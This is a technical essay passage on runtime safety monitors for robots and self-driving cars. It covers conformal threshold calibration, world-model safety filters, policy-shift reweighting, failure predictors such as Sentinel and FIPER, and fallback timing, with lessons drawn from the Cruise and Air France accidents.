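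Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed some sort of impact and wouldn't have driven on without investigating. Under the strict rule, a car likewise stays put after each collision until someone has established what it hit. The rule would have had little downside here, because collisions are rare. Builders could test it by having the car strike a dummy from the front while the lidar can see only a raised leg, then comparing the recorded impact location with the true one.

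### What accident reports reveal about frequency

Both accidents show that a monitor's default can fail in this way, but not how often it does. Investigators start from a disaster and work backwards, so they don't see the times the same default did no harm.

Quinn Emanuel's report in the Cruise filing describes the collision as the company's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. If such injuries occur independently and at a constant rate, one in five million miles is compatible, at the 95% level, with rates from about one in 0.9 million miles to about one in 200 million. Even this range is doubtful, because the injury determined when people counted the miles. The range also describes pedestrian injuries rather than errors in locating an impact. To estimate how often the software puts an impact on the wrong side of the car, an analyst would need a record of all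 collisions, including harmless ones.

The BEA partly addressed this problem by comparing the accident with seventeen other flights in similar conditions. Those crews also seemed to find the situation hard to analyse, and they rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure. This suggests the difficulty wasn't unique to one crew. But the comparison covers only events for which reports or statements existed, so it doesn't give a rate for all flights through ice crystals, let alone for stall warnings that fall silent.

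The Cruise evidence has further limits. Cruise hired both Quinn Emanuel and Exponent. Exponent relied on company data, couldn't guarantee its completeness, and didn't review Cruise's overall safety systems. Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told regulators and the media, and left the assessment of the cars' safety to engineers. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that the public version of the technical analysis is heavily redacted, and describes Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants. The account of events is detailed and draws on video and sensor recordings, but outsiders can't check much of the reasoning about the software.

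A builder who needs a rate has to collect the data before an accident. The monitor should log every "unknown" with its cause, its duration and what the agent did next, and someone should establish the true state in a random sample of them. The sample has to include cases that ended well, which accident reports leave out.

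## Calibrating the monitor for the states the agent will reach

Builders use recorded runs to train a monitor and then to set its alarm threshold. Both steps can go wrong if the agent later reaches states that are rare in the recordings. Monitors that predict with a world model are especially vulnerable because they judge an action by its predicted outcome, and predictions are least reliable where data are scarce.

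### How a world model can predict a safe outcome

A latent safety filter starts from a margin ℓ(z), which a classifier computes from the latent z and which is negative when the robot has failed. An algorithm then learns a safety value:

V(z) = the smaller of ℓ(z) and the highest V(z′) that any action can reach.

Here z′ is the latent that the world model predicts after the action. V(z) is the worst margin the robot will meet if it always takes the safest action, so a negative value means that no action can prevent failure. The filter permits an action if V(z′) is above a small threshold. Otherwise a fallback replaces it with the action that has the highest value. The algorithm learns both V and the fallback from runs that the world model predicts, so an error in the world model affects both.

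Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car that has to avoid two regions, but the recordings never show it driving into one of them. When the world model predicts what would happen if the car drove into that region, the car in the prediction enters it and then jumps to a safe position. A filter that learns from this prediction will let the car drive in.

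Seo and colleagues explain that world models often respond to unfamiliar inputs with familiar-looking predictions. If most of the recordings are safe, these predictions will usually look safe too. The safety value makes this worse because it takes the best result over all actions. Suppose ten actions all lead to a crash, and the model has a 5% chance of wrongly predicting an escape for each. If these errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one action looks like an escape, which is enough to make the value positive.

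Video prediction models have a similar weakness. *ICAT* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on cases based on real incident reports and safety manuals, and found that they often play down or omit signs of danger and the severe outcomes of hazardous actions.

### Using disagreement as a warning

Checking whether the predicted latent looks familiar is not enough, because the false prediction also looks familiar. Seo and colleagues tested this check on a car whose recordings contained no failures. The resulting filter detected only 56% of the unsafe states, while their own filter, UNISafe, detected 95%.

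UNISafe predicts the next latent with an ensemble of five or ten small networks, trained on the same data but from different random starting weights. Each network outputs a bell-shaped distribution, and the filter computes their disagreement u as the entropy of the averaged distribution minus the average of the separate entropies. If all the networks predict the same wide spread, u is zero, and the spread reflects noise in the system. If each predicts a narrow spread around a different outcome, u is large, which suggests that they had too little data.

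The filter counts a predicted step as a failure if u exceeds a limit c. It does this by replacing the margin ℓ(z) with the smaller of ℓ(z) and κ(c − u), where κ is a positive constant. The safety value then also falls in states from which the robot can't avoid reaching unfamiliar ones. In a further version, the robot halts if u exceeds c even for the fallback's action. This halt resembles the "unknown" output described earlier.

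For a simulated task with a stack of blocks, Seo and colleagues set the limit c from 100 held-out runs. For each run, they found the level that 95% of the disagreement values stayed below, then set c to the 96th smallest of these 100 levels. A new run from the same source then has at least a 95% chance of keeping 95% of its steps below c. This bounds the false alarms on familiar runs, but not the share of unfamiliar hazards that the filter misses.

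In the block task, the robot had to pull out the middle block without dropping the top one. The filters had learned from runs of one task policy. Seo and colleagues also tested them with a second policy, trained to imitate 200 safe runs.

| Task policy | Filter | Failed | Succeeded safely | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| Original | Without disagreement | 30% | 68% | 1% |
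| Original | UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| Second | None | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| Second | Without disagreement | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| Second | UNISafe | 15% | 57% | 28% |

With the second policy, the filter without disagreement did worse than no filter. The change of policy may have caused this, although the two policies also differ in other ways. UNISafe kept the failure rate low but left more than a quarter of runs unfinished. With the original policy, it overrode 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the other filter.

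Seo and colleagues tested the filters on a real robot arm playing Jenga by replaying the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. The tower collapsed again in 82% of the replays with the filter that ignored disagreement and in 8% with UNISafe.

More data can reduce the need for this remedy. In another test with the simulated car, Seo and colleagues combined 1,000 expert runs that never entered an unsafe state with random runs, some of which did. With 50 random runs, balanced accuracy was 84% for the filter without disagreement and 93% for UNISafe. With 500, both reached 97%.

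### Comparing the prediction with the next observation

An ensemble reveals missing knowledge only if its members disagree. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. Every network in the ensemble had learned the old speed, so they all made the same wrong prediction. Their disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, and it stayed below the limit until the car hit an obstacle.

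Cao and Bansal instead measure the distance between the latent that the world model predicted and the one that the encoder infers from the next observation. They compute a radius from the recent distances. The filter then searches all latents within that radius of its next prediction and uses the lowest safety value it finds. The filter behaves almost normally while the model is accurate, but as errors grow, the search widens and the filter intervenes earlier. A cap keeps the search from going too far from the prediction. In the slippery zone, the error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

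Cao and Bansal also compared the filters on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With only the world model's ordinary errors, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. They then delayed the images or changed the time step that the model assumed. Under these conditions, their filter had the highest success rate. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate, but it often stalled because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar.

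In 480 runs, they replayed recorded actions under each filter on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the images arrived ten frames late, about two-thirds of a second, their filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best of the others. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe also did well, because it detected that the movement was unfamiliar.

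Prediction error appears only after the world has departed from the prediction, so measuring it helps only if a surprising observation arrives while the robot still has time to act. Disagreement within an ensemble can warn before the robot moves, so it makes sense to use both, but both can miss the same hazard. If the delivery robot's model treats a glass door as an open doorway, every image on the way to the glass matches the prediction, and the members of an ensemble trained on open doorways may agree throughout. There is also no prediction error if the encoder drops the dangerous feature, as in the two-coordinate system described earlier.

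### Setting a threshold from 598 hazards

Conformal calibration sets the alarm threshold from recorded examples so that the miss rate stays below a chosen target. The maze experiment of Mootz and colleagues shows the procedure, with a target of 2%:

1. Finish training the classifier, so that the calibration examples can't influence its scores.
2. Record new runs and take one hazard from each run that contains any. This gave 598 hazards.
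3. Compute the classifier's score for each hazard, where a higher score means more danger, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Multiply the target by the number of hazards plus one, 0.02 × 599 = 11.98, and round down to 11.
5. Set the threshold at the 11th smallest score. The filter refuses any action that scores at least this high.

The extra one in step 4 stands for the next hazard, the one that the filter will have to judge. If that hazard comes from the same source as the other 598, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the combined order. The filter accepts it only if it takes one of the lowest 11 places, which has a probability of

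11 / 599 ≈ 1.8%.

This argument holds for any score, even one from a poor classifier. But a poor classifier gives some hazards low scores, which lowers the threshold and makes the filter refuse more safe actions.

The number of hazards limits how strict the target can be. The result in step 4 must be at least 1, so a 2% target needs at least 49 hazards and a 0.1% target needs 999. Near this limit, the threshold depends on a single unusual case. At a 0.2% target, the maze threshold is the lowest of the 598 scores, and the filter on the planner's latent refused 67% of safe actions, compared with 30% at 2%.

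The 1.8% is an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have collected. The true miss rate varies from set to set, following a known distribution, as Seo and colleagues note. With 598 hazards, it lies between about 1% and 2.8% for nine sets out of ten, and it exceeds 2% for roughly a third of all sets.

The target also applies to each hazard, not each day of work. If misses are independent and the agent runs into 50 hazards, the filter has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of missing at least one. An agent that produces twice as many hazards will have about twice as many accidents at the same miss rate.

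### How a new policy breaks the guarantee

The claim that every place in the order is equally likely assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping calibration cases and new cases would not change their joint distribution. Exchangeability holds, for instance, if all cases are independent draws from the same source. Successive moments of one run are not independent, which is a reason to take only one hazard from each run, or to calibrate on whole runs as Seo and colleagues did.

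A new policy breaks the assumption by changing the source of the hazards. Suppose the delivery robot's builder calibrated its monitor on 600 hazards, 30 of them blank walls. Under a new policy, the robot then cuts corners more sharply and gets too close to walls far more often.

| Hazard | Share under old policy | Share under new policy | Missed by the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 5% | 40% | 20% |
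| Everything else | 95% | 60% | 1% |

The overall miss rate was 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.95%, just within a 2% target. Under the new policy it is 0.40 × 20% + 0.60 × 1% = 8.6%, although the camera, classifier and threshold are unchanged.

The monitor's interventions can also break the assumption, because the fallback takes the robot into states that the calibration runs may not contain. Cao and Bansal point out that this can invalidate their guarantee if the calibration data include no recoveries.

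### Reweighting the old recordings

If the builder knows how the new policy changes the mix of cases, the old recordings may still be usable once they are reweighted. In the example, blank walls are 0.40 / 0.05 = 8 times as common among the hazards as before, so each recorded wall should get a weight of 8. Each of the other hazards should get a weight of 0.60 / 0.95 ≈ 0.63.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, derive such weights for any agent that follows a policy. With ρ again for how often the agent visits each state, let π(a | s) be how often it chooses action a in state s, and K(y | s, a) how often the outcome y follows. The probability of a complete step is

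old policy: ρ_old(s) × π_old(a | s) × K(y | s, a)
new policy: ρ_new(s) × π_new(a | s) × K(y | s, a).

K describes the world, which the new policy doesn't change, so it cancels when the second line is divided by the first:

w(s, a) = [ρ_new(s) / ρ_old(s)] × [π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)].

If the new policy reaches a certain corner three times as often and turns sharply there twice as often, a recorded sharp turn at that corner gets a weight of 6.

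The builder finds the threshold by adding up weights instead of counting hazards. The threshold is the highest recorded score for which the lower-scoring hazards and the new case together have at most 2% of the total weight. With equal weights, this is again the 11th smallest of the 598 scores, since the ten hazards below it and the new case make 11 out of 599.

The new case's own weight makes the monitor more careful where it has little relevant data. In the example, the weights of the 600 hazards add up to 600. A new case with a weight of 20 would bring the total to 620 and make up 3.2% of it. That is more than 2%, so the monitor would have to refuse the action whatever its score.

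The builder can estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish inputs recorded under the old policy from inputs recorded under the new one. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input an 80% chance of coming from the new policy, that input's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The new inputs don't need to be labeled safe or unsafe, but someone has to collect them by running the new policy in a simulator or under supervision.

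Mittal and Gupta tested the method on a world model's prediction sets. Each set contains all outcomes within a certain distance of the model's prediction, and calibration determines the distance needed for the set to contain the true outcome 90% of the time. They used 192 steps recorded on real robot arms, drawing mostly small movements for calibration and mostly large ones for testing. The model predicted the large movements less accurately.

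| Shift towards large movements | Unweighted | Reweighted | Reweighted, weights capped at 5 | Effective number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| Weak | 81.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| Medium | 69.0% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| Strong | 55.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

Under the strongest shift, sets that should have contained the outcome 90% of the time contained it only 55.0% of the time. Reweighting raised this to 90.9% without changing the world model.

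The last column gives the effective number of calibration cases under reweighting without the cap, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It falls because a few heavily weighted cases dominate the result. The 600 hazards in the delivery robot's example would have an effective number of about 168. Under the strongest shift, capping the weights raises the effective number from 73 to 125, but the capped weights no longer match the new policy, and the share of outcomes inside the sets drops to 83.8%.

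The experiment's setup favoured the method. Mittal and Gupta drew the same 192 steps in different proportions instead of running a new policy, and they gave their classifier the exact feature that determined those proportions. A real change of policy can cause differences that nobody measured, and it can lead the agent to states that the old recordings don't contain.

For such states ρ_old(s) is zero, so the weight is undefined and there is no recorded score to apply it to. If the old policy had never come close to a blank wall, reweighting the other hazards could not show how the monitor scores one. A classifier may hide this problem. Mittal and Gupta restrict its output to between 5% and 95%, which caps every weight at 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, so a state that the old policy never visited would look merely rare. If the classifier almost always recognises certain inputs as new, the builder should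 collect recordings of them, and the monitor should report "unknown" for them until then.

The weights are also wrong if K changes. If the floor becomes slippery, for example, the same action in the same state has a different outcome, and giving the old outcomes more weight doesn't correct for that.

### Adjusting the threshold during operation

Adaptive conformal inference, which Cao and Bansal use to set their radius, requires no knowledge of either policy. It keeps a running value α_t and chooses the radius so that a share α_t of the past errors would have exceeded it. After each step it updates the value:

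α_(t+1) = α_t + λ × (target − miss).

Here "miss" is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how fast α_t adjusts. Cao and Bansal use a target of 0.2 and λ = 0.05. A miss lowers α_t by 0.04, which widens the radius, and a step without a miss raises α_t by 0.01. Four steps without a miss therefore offset one miss, which keeps the long-run average close to one miss in five steps.

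After T steps, the average differs from the target by at most

(0.8 + 0.05) / (0.05 × T) = 17 / T.

This bound needs no assumption about where the data come from, so it holds however the policy changes, but it is loose at first. After 100 steps it allows a miss rate of 37%, and it comes within one percentage point of the target only after 1,700 steps, or almost two minutes at 15 steps per second.

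The cap on the radius weakens the guarantee further. With the settings from the tomato experiment, Cao and Bansal's theorem guarantees only that, after 100 steps, there is at least a 75% chance that no more than 62% of the errors exceeded the radius. The filter may do much better than this bound in practice. The 62% also refers to prediction errors outside the radius, most of which need not lead to harm.

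An average over time doesn't control when the misses happen. They can cluster just after the agent enters new states, before the radius has grown, which may be when the monitor matters most.

The method also depends on quick feedback. The next observation shows how wrong a prediction was, but a missed hazard is usually discovered only through an accident. When the monitor blocks an action, nobody finds out whether the action would have been harmful. Adaptive thresholds are therefore better suited to tracking a world model's errors than to learning from missed hazards.

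### Limiting the change of policy

A builder who also controls the agent can instead let it change only as much as the old data can support. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with one policy known to be safe enough and a new one that performs better but is untested. It limits how many times more likely any action can be under the new policy than under the safe one.

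If the limit is 3, no harmful action can become more than three times as likely in the same situation. If the safe policy causes harm in 0.5% of cases, the changed policy would cause it in at most 1.5%. The changed policy also cannot take actions that the safe policy never takes, so no weight has a zero in its denominator.

This simple calculation assumes that every harmful action becomes three times as likely, so it is usually too pessimistic. Prinster and colleagues instead estimate the expected loss at each limit by reweighting the safe policy's recorded cases, with an allowance for the finite amount of data. Their method starts from the strictest limit and loosens it, stopping before the estimate would exceed the user's tolerance. Choosing the loosest limit with an acceptable estimate, even when a stricter one had failed, would favour policies whose risk the data happen to understate.

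During operation, the agent proposes actions and randomly rejects some of them so that the remaining actions stay within the limit. The user can change the tolerance without retraining either policy. Prinster and colleagues tested this approach on choosing which data to collect and on designing biological sequences. In sequence design, a moderate restriction even improved the results, because the agent tried fewer designs that couldn't work.

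Robots add a difficulty because their actions determine their later states. If each action can become 1.1 times as likely, a sequence of 50 actions can become 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as likely. A small change in each decision can therefore take the robot to states that the safe policy hardly ever reached. Prinster and colleagues also assume that the environment stays the same. A cautious builder would make one limited change, record the agent's behavior under supervision, and recalibrate on those recordings before allowing the next change.

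| Method | What it bounds | What it needs | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | The chance of missing one new case | State and action frequencies under both policies | States absent from the recordings, changes in the world |
| Adaptive threshold | The average miss rate over a long run | Feedback after every step | Short runs, the moments after a sudden change |
| Limited policy change | The expected loss after a restricted step | Recordings from a safe policy, action probabilities of both policies | Changes in the world, states that drift over many actions |

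### What an average can hide

These bounds all apply to averages over different kinds of hazard. A monitor with a target miss rate of 2% can miss every glass door and still meet the target, as long as glass doors make up no more than 2% of hazards and it catches all the others. The maze filter that met its overall target but often missed the block was a milder case. Reweighting corrects the proportions for a new policy, but the result is still an average. An adaptive threshold can also meet its target despite repeated misses at glass doors, because long stretches of empty corridor offset them in the average.

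Calibrating a separate threshold for each kind of hazard, using the same five steps, fixes this problem. If the monitor can't distinguish the kinds during operation, it has to use the lowest of these thresholds. This may cause many needless refusals, as in the rice-pouring experiment without the touch sensor.

Separate calibration also needs enough examples of each kind. The 30 blank walls in the delivery robot's data are too few for a 2% target, which requires 49. They would support a 5% target, with the threshold at the lowest of their 30 scores. The builder can collect more by placing the robot in front of walls on purpose. Walls will then be overrepresented in the recordings, but this does no harm because each kind has its own threshold. However, the distances, angles and lighting must match those the agent's own mistakes produce, or the 49 walls will not be exchangeable with the next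 wall the robot meets.

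## Raising the alarm in time and handing over control

A calibrated threshold is most reliable up to the agent's first mistake, while the observations still resemble those in the calibration runs. Raising the alarm at the first mistake also gives the fallback the most time to act.

### Calibrating for the first fault

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, calibrate the alarm threshold of a monitor for robots that estimate their own position with a learned vision system. The designer decides how large an estimation error the controller can tolerate, and any larger error counts as a perception fault. From each calibration run that contains a fault, they keep only the monitor's anomaly score at the first fault, then use conformal calibration to set the threshold from these scores.

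Using only the first fault helps the calibration data match the new run. Suppose the calibration runs use the same controller as the deployed robot, plus a supervisor who knows the true state and triggers the fallback at the first fault. If the deployed monitor misses the first fault, it has raised no alarm up to that point and so hasn't influenced the run, which has gone just as it would have under the supervisor.

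The method limits the probability that the monitor stays silent up to and including the first fault, in runs that have one:

miss rate ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV.

Here δ is the chosen target, n is the number of recorded first faults, and TV is the total variation distance between first faults in calibration and in deployment. With a target of 5% and 99 recorded first faults, the bound is 6% if TV is zero. If a tenth of the first faults in deployment are of a kind not in the recordings, and the rest occur in the same proportions as in the recordings, TV is 10% and the bound rises to 16%. New weather can change which first faults occur, so it can weaken the guarantee even if the policy stays the same.

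Sinha and colleagues tested the method on an aircraft taxiing down a runway in a flight simulator. Its vision network was trained on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, but in the tests the weather could worsen during a run. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. The miss rate stayed below the bound at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero even with a tolerance of 5%. With a tolerance of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the aircraft that the monitor stopped would otherwise have left it.

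The guarantee covers only faults in perception. If the delivery robot locates a wall correctly but turns into it anyway, there is no perception fault to detect. The same reasoning could work for a policy's first wrong action, but someone would have to mark that action in every calibration run.

### A fallback that does not need the failed sensor

A timely alarm helps little if the fallback depends on the information that has just become unreliable. Sinha and colleagues therefore let the fallback use only measurements that they assume stay accurate, such as the aircraft's speed. They also define a recovery set, a group of states in which the robot can stay safe using those measurements alone. For example, a drone that has landed in a field can stay safe without detecting obstacles.

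Their controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. At each step it makes two plans, one for the task and one that reaches the recovery set despite wind and tolerable estimation errors. Both plans must begin with the same action. If the monitor raises an alarm after that action, the rest of the second plan is still valid, and the robot can follow it without the camera.

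A simulated drone crossing a busy road shows why the second plan must exist in advance. The drone can land safely on either side but not on the road. With two plans, it slows down as it approaches and keeps a landing on the near side possible until it finds a plan that reaches the far side. A comparison drone flew as the task required, looked for a landing plan only after its vision had failed, and came down on the road. The simulation gave the two-plan controller a perfect alarm, so the experiment tested the fallback but not detection.

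### Unfamiliar does not mean dangerous

Many anomaly scores measure how unfamiliar an observation is, which is only loosely related to danger. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, illustrate this with a simulated cart that balances a pole. They changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass, then ran the trained controller 100 times with each setting. In many settings, the cart's movements were very unlikely given the training data, yet the pole stayed well within its permitted angle. The controller handled different pole masses, for instance, but did worse as gravity increased.

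A monitor that treats anything unfamiliar as a failure can be useless in a new environment. In a simulation by Agia and colleagues, two robots closed boxes of different sizes from those in training and succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that compared images with familiar ones raised an alarm in every successful run. A detector that checked whether the robots' plans were consistent raised no alarm in 93% of the successful runs and caught 99% of the failures.

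The opposite error, trusting a hazard that looks familiar, such as the glass door, is more dangerous.

Lin and colleagues instead use a monitor that predicts the system's next few states and calculates the smallest safety margin among them, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the required clearance. The monitor raises an alarm if that margin is smaller than an allowance for prediction error, which it adjusts during operation based on the predictor's recent errors. They also retrain the predictor on cases where it did badly, to keep the allowance from growing so large that the monitor always raises an alarm.

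For this approach, Lin and colleagues assume error-free knowledge of the map, the obstacles and the system's state, which the robot facing a blank wall doesn't have. In the two driving experiments, their monitor predicts only five steps ahead, so even a perfect prediction would come too late for a car that needs six steps to brake.

### Combining two kinds of evidence

Sentinel, a 2024 monitor by Agia and colleagues, combines a fast check with a slow one. The fast check uses the overlap between successive action chunks. If a robot plans ten actions and carries out two, its next plan covers the remaining eight again. The monitor samples many versions of both plans, measures how much their distributions differ over the shared steps, and adds up these differences during the run. A robot whose plans keep switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right builds up a high total.

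The slow check sends a video of the run, a description of the task and the elapsed time to a vision-language model, which judges whether the robot is making progress. It can catch a robot that moves smoothly but puts an object in the wrong place. GPT-4o, one of the models Agia and colleagues used, took 14.0 seconds on average to answer. They accept this delay because they expect a lack of progress to be less urgent than erratic movements.

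Sentinel stops the robot if either check raises an alarm. In 20 runs of a real robot pushing a chair, ten of which failed, the fast check caught eight failures and the slow one caught nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm. Agia and colleagues point out that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and doesn't aim to predict them.

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) aim to give earlier warnings. Their monitor, FIPER, checks for unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions at the same time.

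To measure unfamiliarity, they feed the policy encoder's representation to two small networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other is trained on successful runs to reproduce the first one's output. The second network does this well for inputs like those it was trained on and badly for others, so the difference between the two outputs serves as a novelty score.

For the actions, FIPER samples a batch of possible action chunks and estimates their entropy, which is low when the samples fall into a few tight groups and high when they are scattered without forming such groups. Variance would be misleading because a robot that can sensibly grasp a cup from the left or the right produces widely separated actions, even though each belongs to a clear plan.

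FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a short window and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds. When Römer and colleagues used scores from single moments instead, most successful runs caused alarms. When they added up scores from the whole run, as Sentinel's fast check does, they detected failures much later. They concluded that whole-run totals identify failures largely because failed runs last longer.

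The FIPER paper tested the method on three simulated and two real tasks, and compared raising an alarm only when both signs appear with raising one when either does. It also compared three kinds of threshold, all set from successful runs: one value for the whole run, a band that follows the usual course of the score, and a separate value for each time step.

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures predicted | Successes without an alarm | Average time of alarm, as share of longest run |
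|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | Separate for each step | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| Both signs | Band | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| Both signs | One value | 59% | 87% | 45% |
| Either sign | One value | 93% | 43% | 20% |
| Either sign | Band | 98% | 18% | 8% |
| Either sign | Separate for each step | 100% | 5% | 2% |

The monitor that predicted 91% of failures also raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. If one run in ten failed, only about 22% of its alarms would be correct. Raising an alarm on either sign, with the same kind of threshold, caught every failure but interrupted 95% of successful runs, almost as soon as they began. Römer and colleagues recommend the single threshold value for builders who want an alarm on either sign, for instance because a failure could injure someone.

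FIPER also proves an upper limit on false alarms, but only for the band and the single value, not for the setting that produced the 91%. The limit applies to successful runs in familiar conditions. It doesn't cover misses, because FIPER uses no recordings of failures.

Waiting for the second sign can delay the alarm. In a task where a robot folds a rope into a pretzel, the action score alone raised the alarm after 13% of the maximum run length, while FIPER took 33%. FIPER's balanced accuracy was only slightly higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.82. In the glass door example, neither sign may appear.

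### Gathering evidence one step at a time

Sequential testing lets a monitor check for danger after every step while limiting the probability of a false alarm over the whole run. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (October 2026) applies this idea to a certificate that assigns a number to each state. Higher numbers mean more danger, unlike in the safety signals described earlier. The number is at least 1 outside the safe region and must not rise on average while the system is inside it. If the certificate is valid and a run starts at 0.05, the probability of ever leaving the safe region is at most 5%.

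A learned certificate may be wrong, or may become wrong when the robot changes. The monitor tests it by tracking the money of an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 euro and bets before each step that the number will rise. It raises an alarm if the gambler reaches 10 euros. If the certificate is valid, the bets break even at best on average, so the chance of ever reaching 10 euros is at most 10%. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop at 10 euros and take home more than 1 euro on average, which is impossible without a favourable bet. To limit the chance of a false alarm to α, the monitor uses a threshold of 1/α euros.

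After each step, the fortune becomes

new fortune = old fortune × (1 + λ × rise in the number),

where λ is the size of the bet. It can depend on everything seen so far but not on the next step, and it can't exceed 1 divided by the current number, so the fortune never becomes negative. Suppose the number grows by 10% at every step and the gambler always bets the maximum. The fortune also grows by 10% a step, and reaches 10 after 25 steps. The monitor in the experiments bets more when recent rises are consistent and nothing while the number has been falling, so that it doesn't lose evidence during quiet periods.

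The robot-arm experiment with the protective stop, described earlier, used this test on a vision-language-action model in simulation. In each of its 180 faulty runs, either the movement commands were rotated, and in some cases small commands were also ignored, or a constant force acted on the robot's hand. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a permitted box. Without the stop, 46.11% of these runs were unsafe. The result with the stop depended on how much evidence the monitor required early in the run.

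| Fortune needed, from start to end of run | Limit on false alarms per run | Unsafe runs with the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 3.7 to 10 | 27% | 10.56% |
| 10 throughout | 10% | 22.22% |
| Falls from 546 to 10 | 10% | 36.11% |

The best safety result therefore came with the loosest limit on false alarms. None of the 30 fault-free runs triggered an alarm, but 30 runs are too few to show that false alarms are rare.

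The monitor still missed exits that happened quickly. Under some of the strongest faults, the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps (less than two seconds at 20 steps a second), before enough evidence had accumulated. A stricter limit on false alarms would make this worse, because the fortune would have to grow larger before the monitor raised an alarm.

The alarm is evidence against the certificate, but it doesn't predict an accident. In another test, an added disturbance invalidated a certificate and caused alarms in 47% of runs, but the system never left its safe region. The robot experiment also gave the monitor the robot's exact state from the simulator, while a real robot would have to estimate its state from its sensors.

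### The time budget

An alarm prevents harm only if

detection time + decision time + fallback time < time from the mistake to harm.

Detection time includes waiting for the next observation, gathering enough evidence and computing the score. Decision time covers choosing a fallback and switching to it. For braking, the fallback time is the stopping distance divided by the current speed. The robot takes longer than this to stop because it slows down as it covers that distance.

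Suppose the delivery robot turns by mistake towards a wall 2 metres away. Its camera takes ten images a second, and its monitor needs five suspicious images in a row. Waiting for them takes up to 0.5 seconds, and processing takes another 0.1. Switching to the brakes takes 0.1 seconds. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot needs 0.5 metres to stop, which corresponds to 0.33 seconds. The budget is then

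0.6 + 0.1 + 0.33 = 1.03 seconds < 2 / 1.5 = 1.33 seconds.

The robot stops with 0.3 seconds to spare, but this margin disappears quickly at higher speeds because stopping distance grows with the square of speed.

| Speed | Time to the wall | Detection and decision | Braking | Time left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 2.00 s | 0.70 s | 0.22 s | 1.08 s |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.33 s | 0.70 s | 0.33 s | 0.30 s |
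| 2.0 m/s | 1.00 s | 0.70 s | 0.44 s | −0.14 s |

At 2 metres per second, the robot hits the wall even though the monitor raises a correct alarm. A builder could lower the speed limit, use a faster camera or accept an alarm after three images. Accepting the alarm after three images would save 0.2 seconds but cause more false alarms. If a remote operator needed five seconds to take over, none of these speeds would be low enough, and the robot would have to stop before calling the operator.

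The same calculation rules out Sentinel's slow check for urgent hazards. Its 14 seconds would take up almost all of a 15-second run in the barrier experiment. The protective stop fits much better. In one of those runs, the alarm came at step 154, and without the stop the arm left the box at step 206, which leaves 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds, for the decision and the fallback.

The median lead, the time between the alarm and the exit, was also 52 steps in the setting with the best safety result. But this median includes only exits that followed an alarm, so it leaves out the fastest failures. With the constant threshold of 10, the median lead rose to 64 steps, even though no alarm can come earlier under that threshold and more runs became unsafe. The median probably rose because some exits with short leads no longer had an alarm before them and were left out. A builder should count every dangerous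 run, treat a missing alarm as a failure, and report the share of runs in which the budget is met.

Detection times measured from the start of a run, such as FIPER's 30%, don't show whether an alarm comes in time either. An alarm 30% of the way through may come long before the robot drops a cup, or just after. The recordings need to include the moment when harm occurs or becomes unavoidable.

### Testing the handover

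A fallback creates new states, as the Cruise car's pull-over did. The guarantee that Sinha and colleagues give for the period after an alarm therefore depends on their analysis of the fallback, not on the monitor's calibration.

A tester can examine the handover separately from detection by triggering alarms on purpose. These alarms should come at many points in ordinary runs, including difficult ones, such as when the delivery robot is halfway across a junction. Some should come when nothing is wrong, because false alarms will also start the fallback. The tester should delay each alarm by the longest detection time measured. The tester should also disconnect every sensor that the fallback is supposed to work without, because otherwise a fallback that still needs the camera will pass unnoticed.

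The test should continue until the system reaches a state where it can safely remain. It should also check for hazards the monitor doesn't cover. In the robot-arm experiment, a locked arm counted as safe as long as it was inside the box, whatever it was holding.

Running each case twice from the same starting state and random seed, with and without the fallback, shows which accidents the fallback prevented and which it caused. A fallback that prevents 20 collisions and causes five new ones lowers the total by 15, so the total alone can hide the fact that the fallback also causes collisions.

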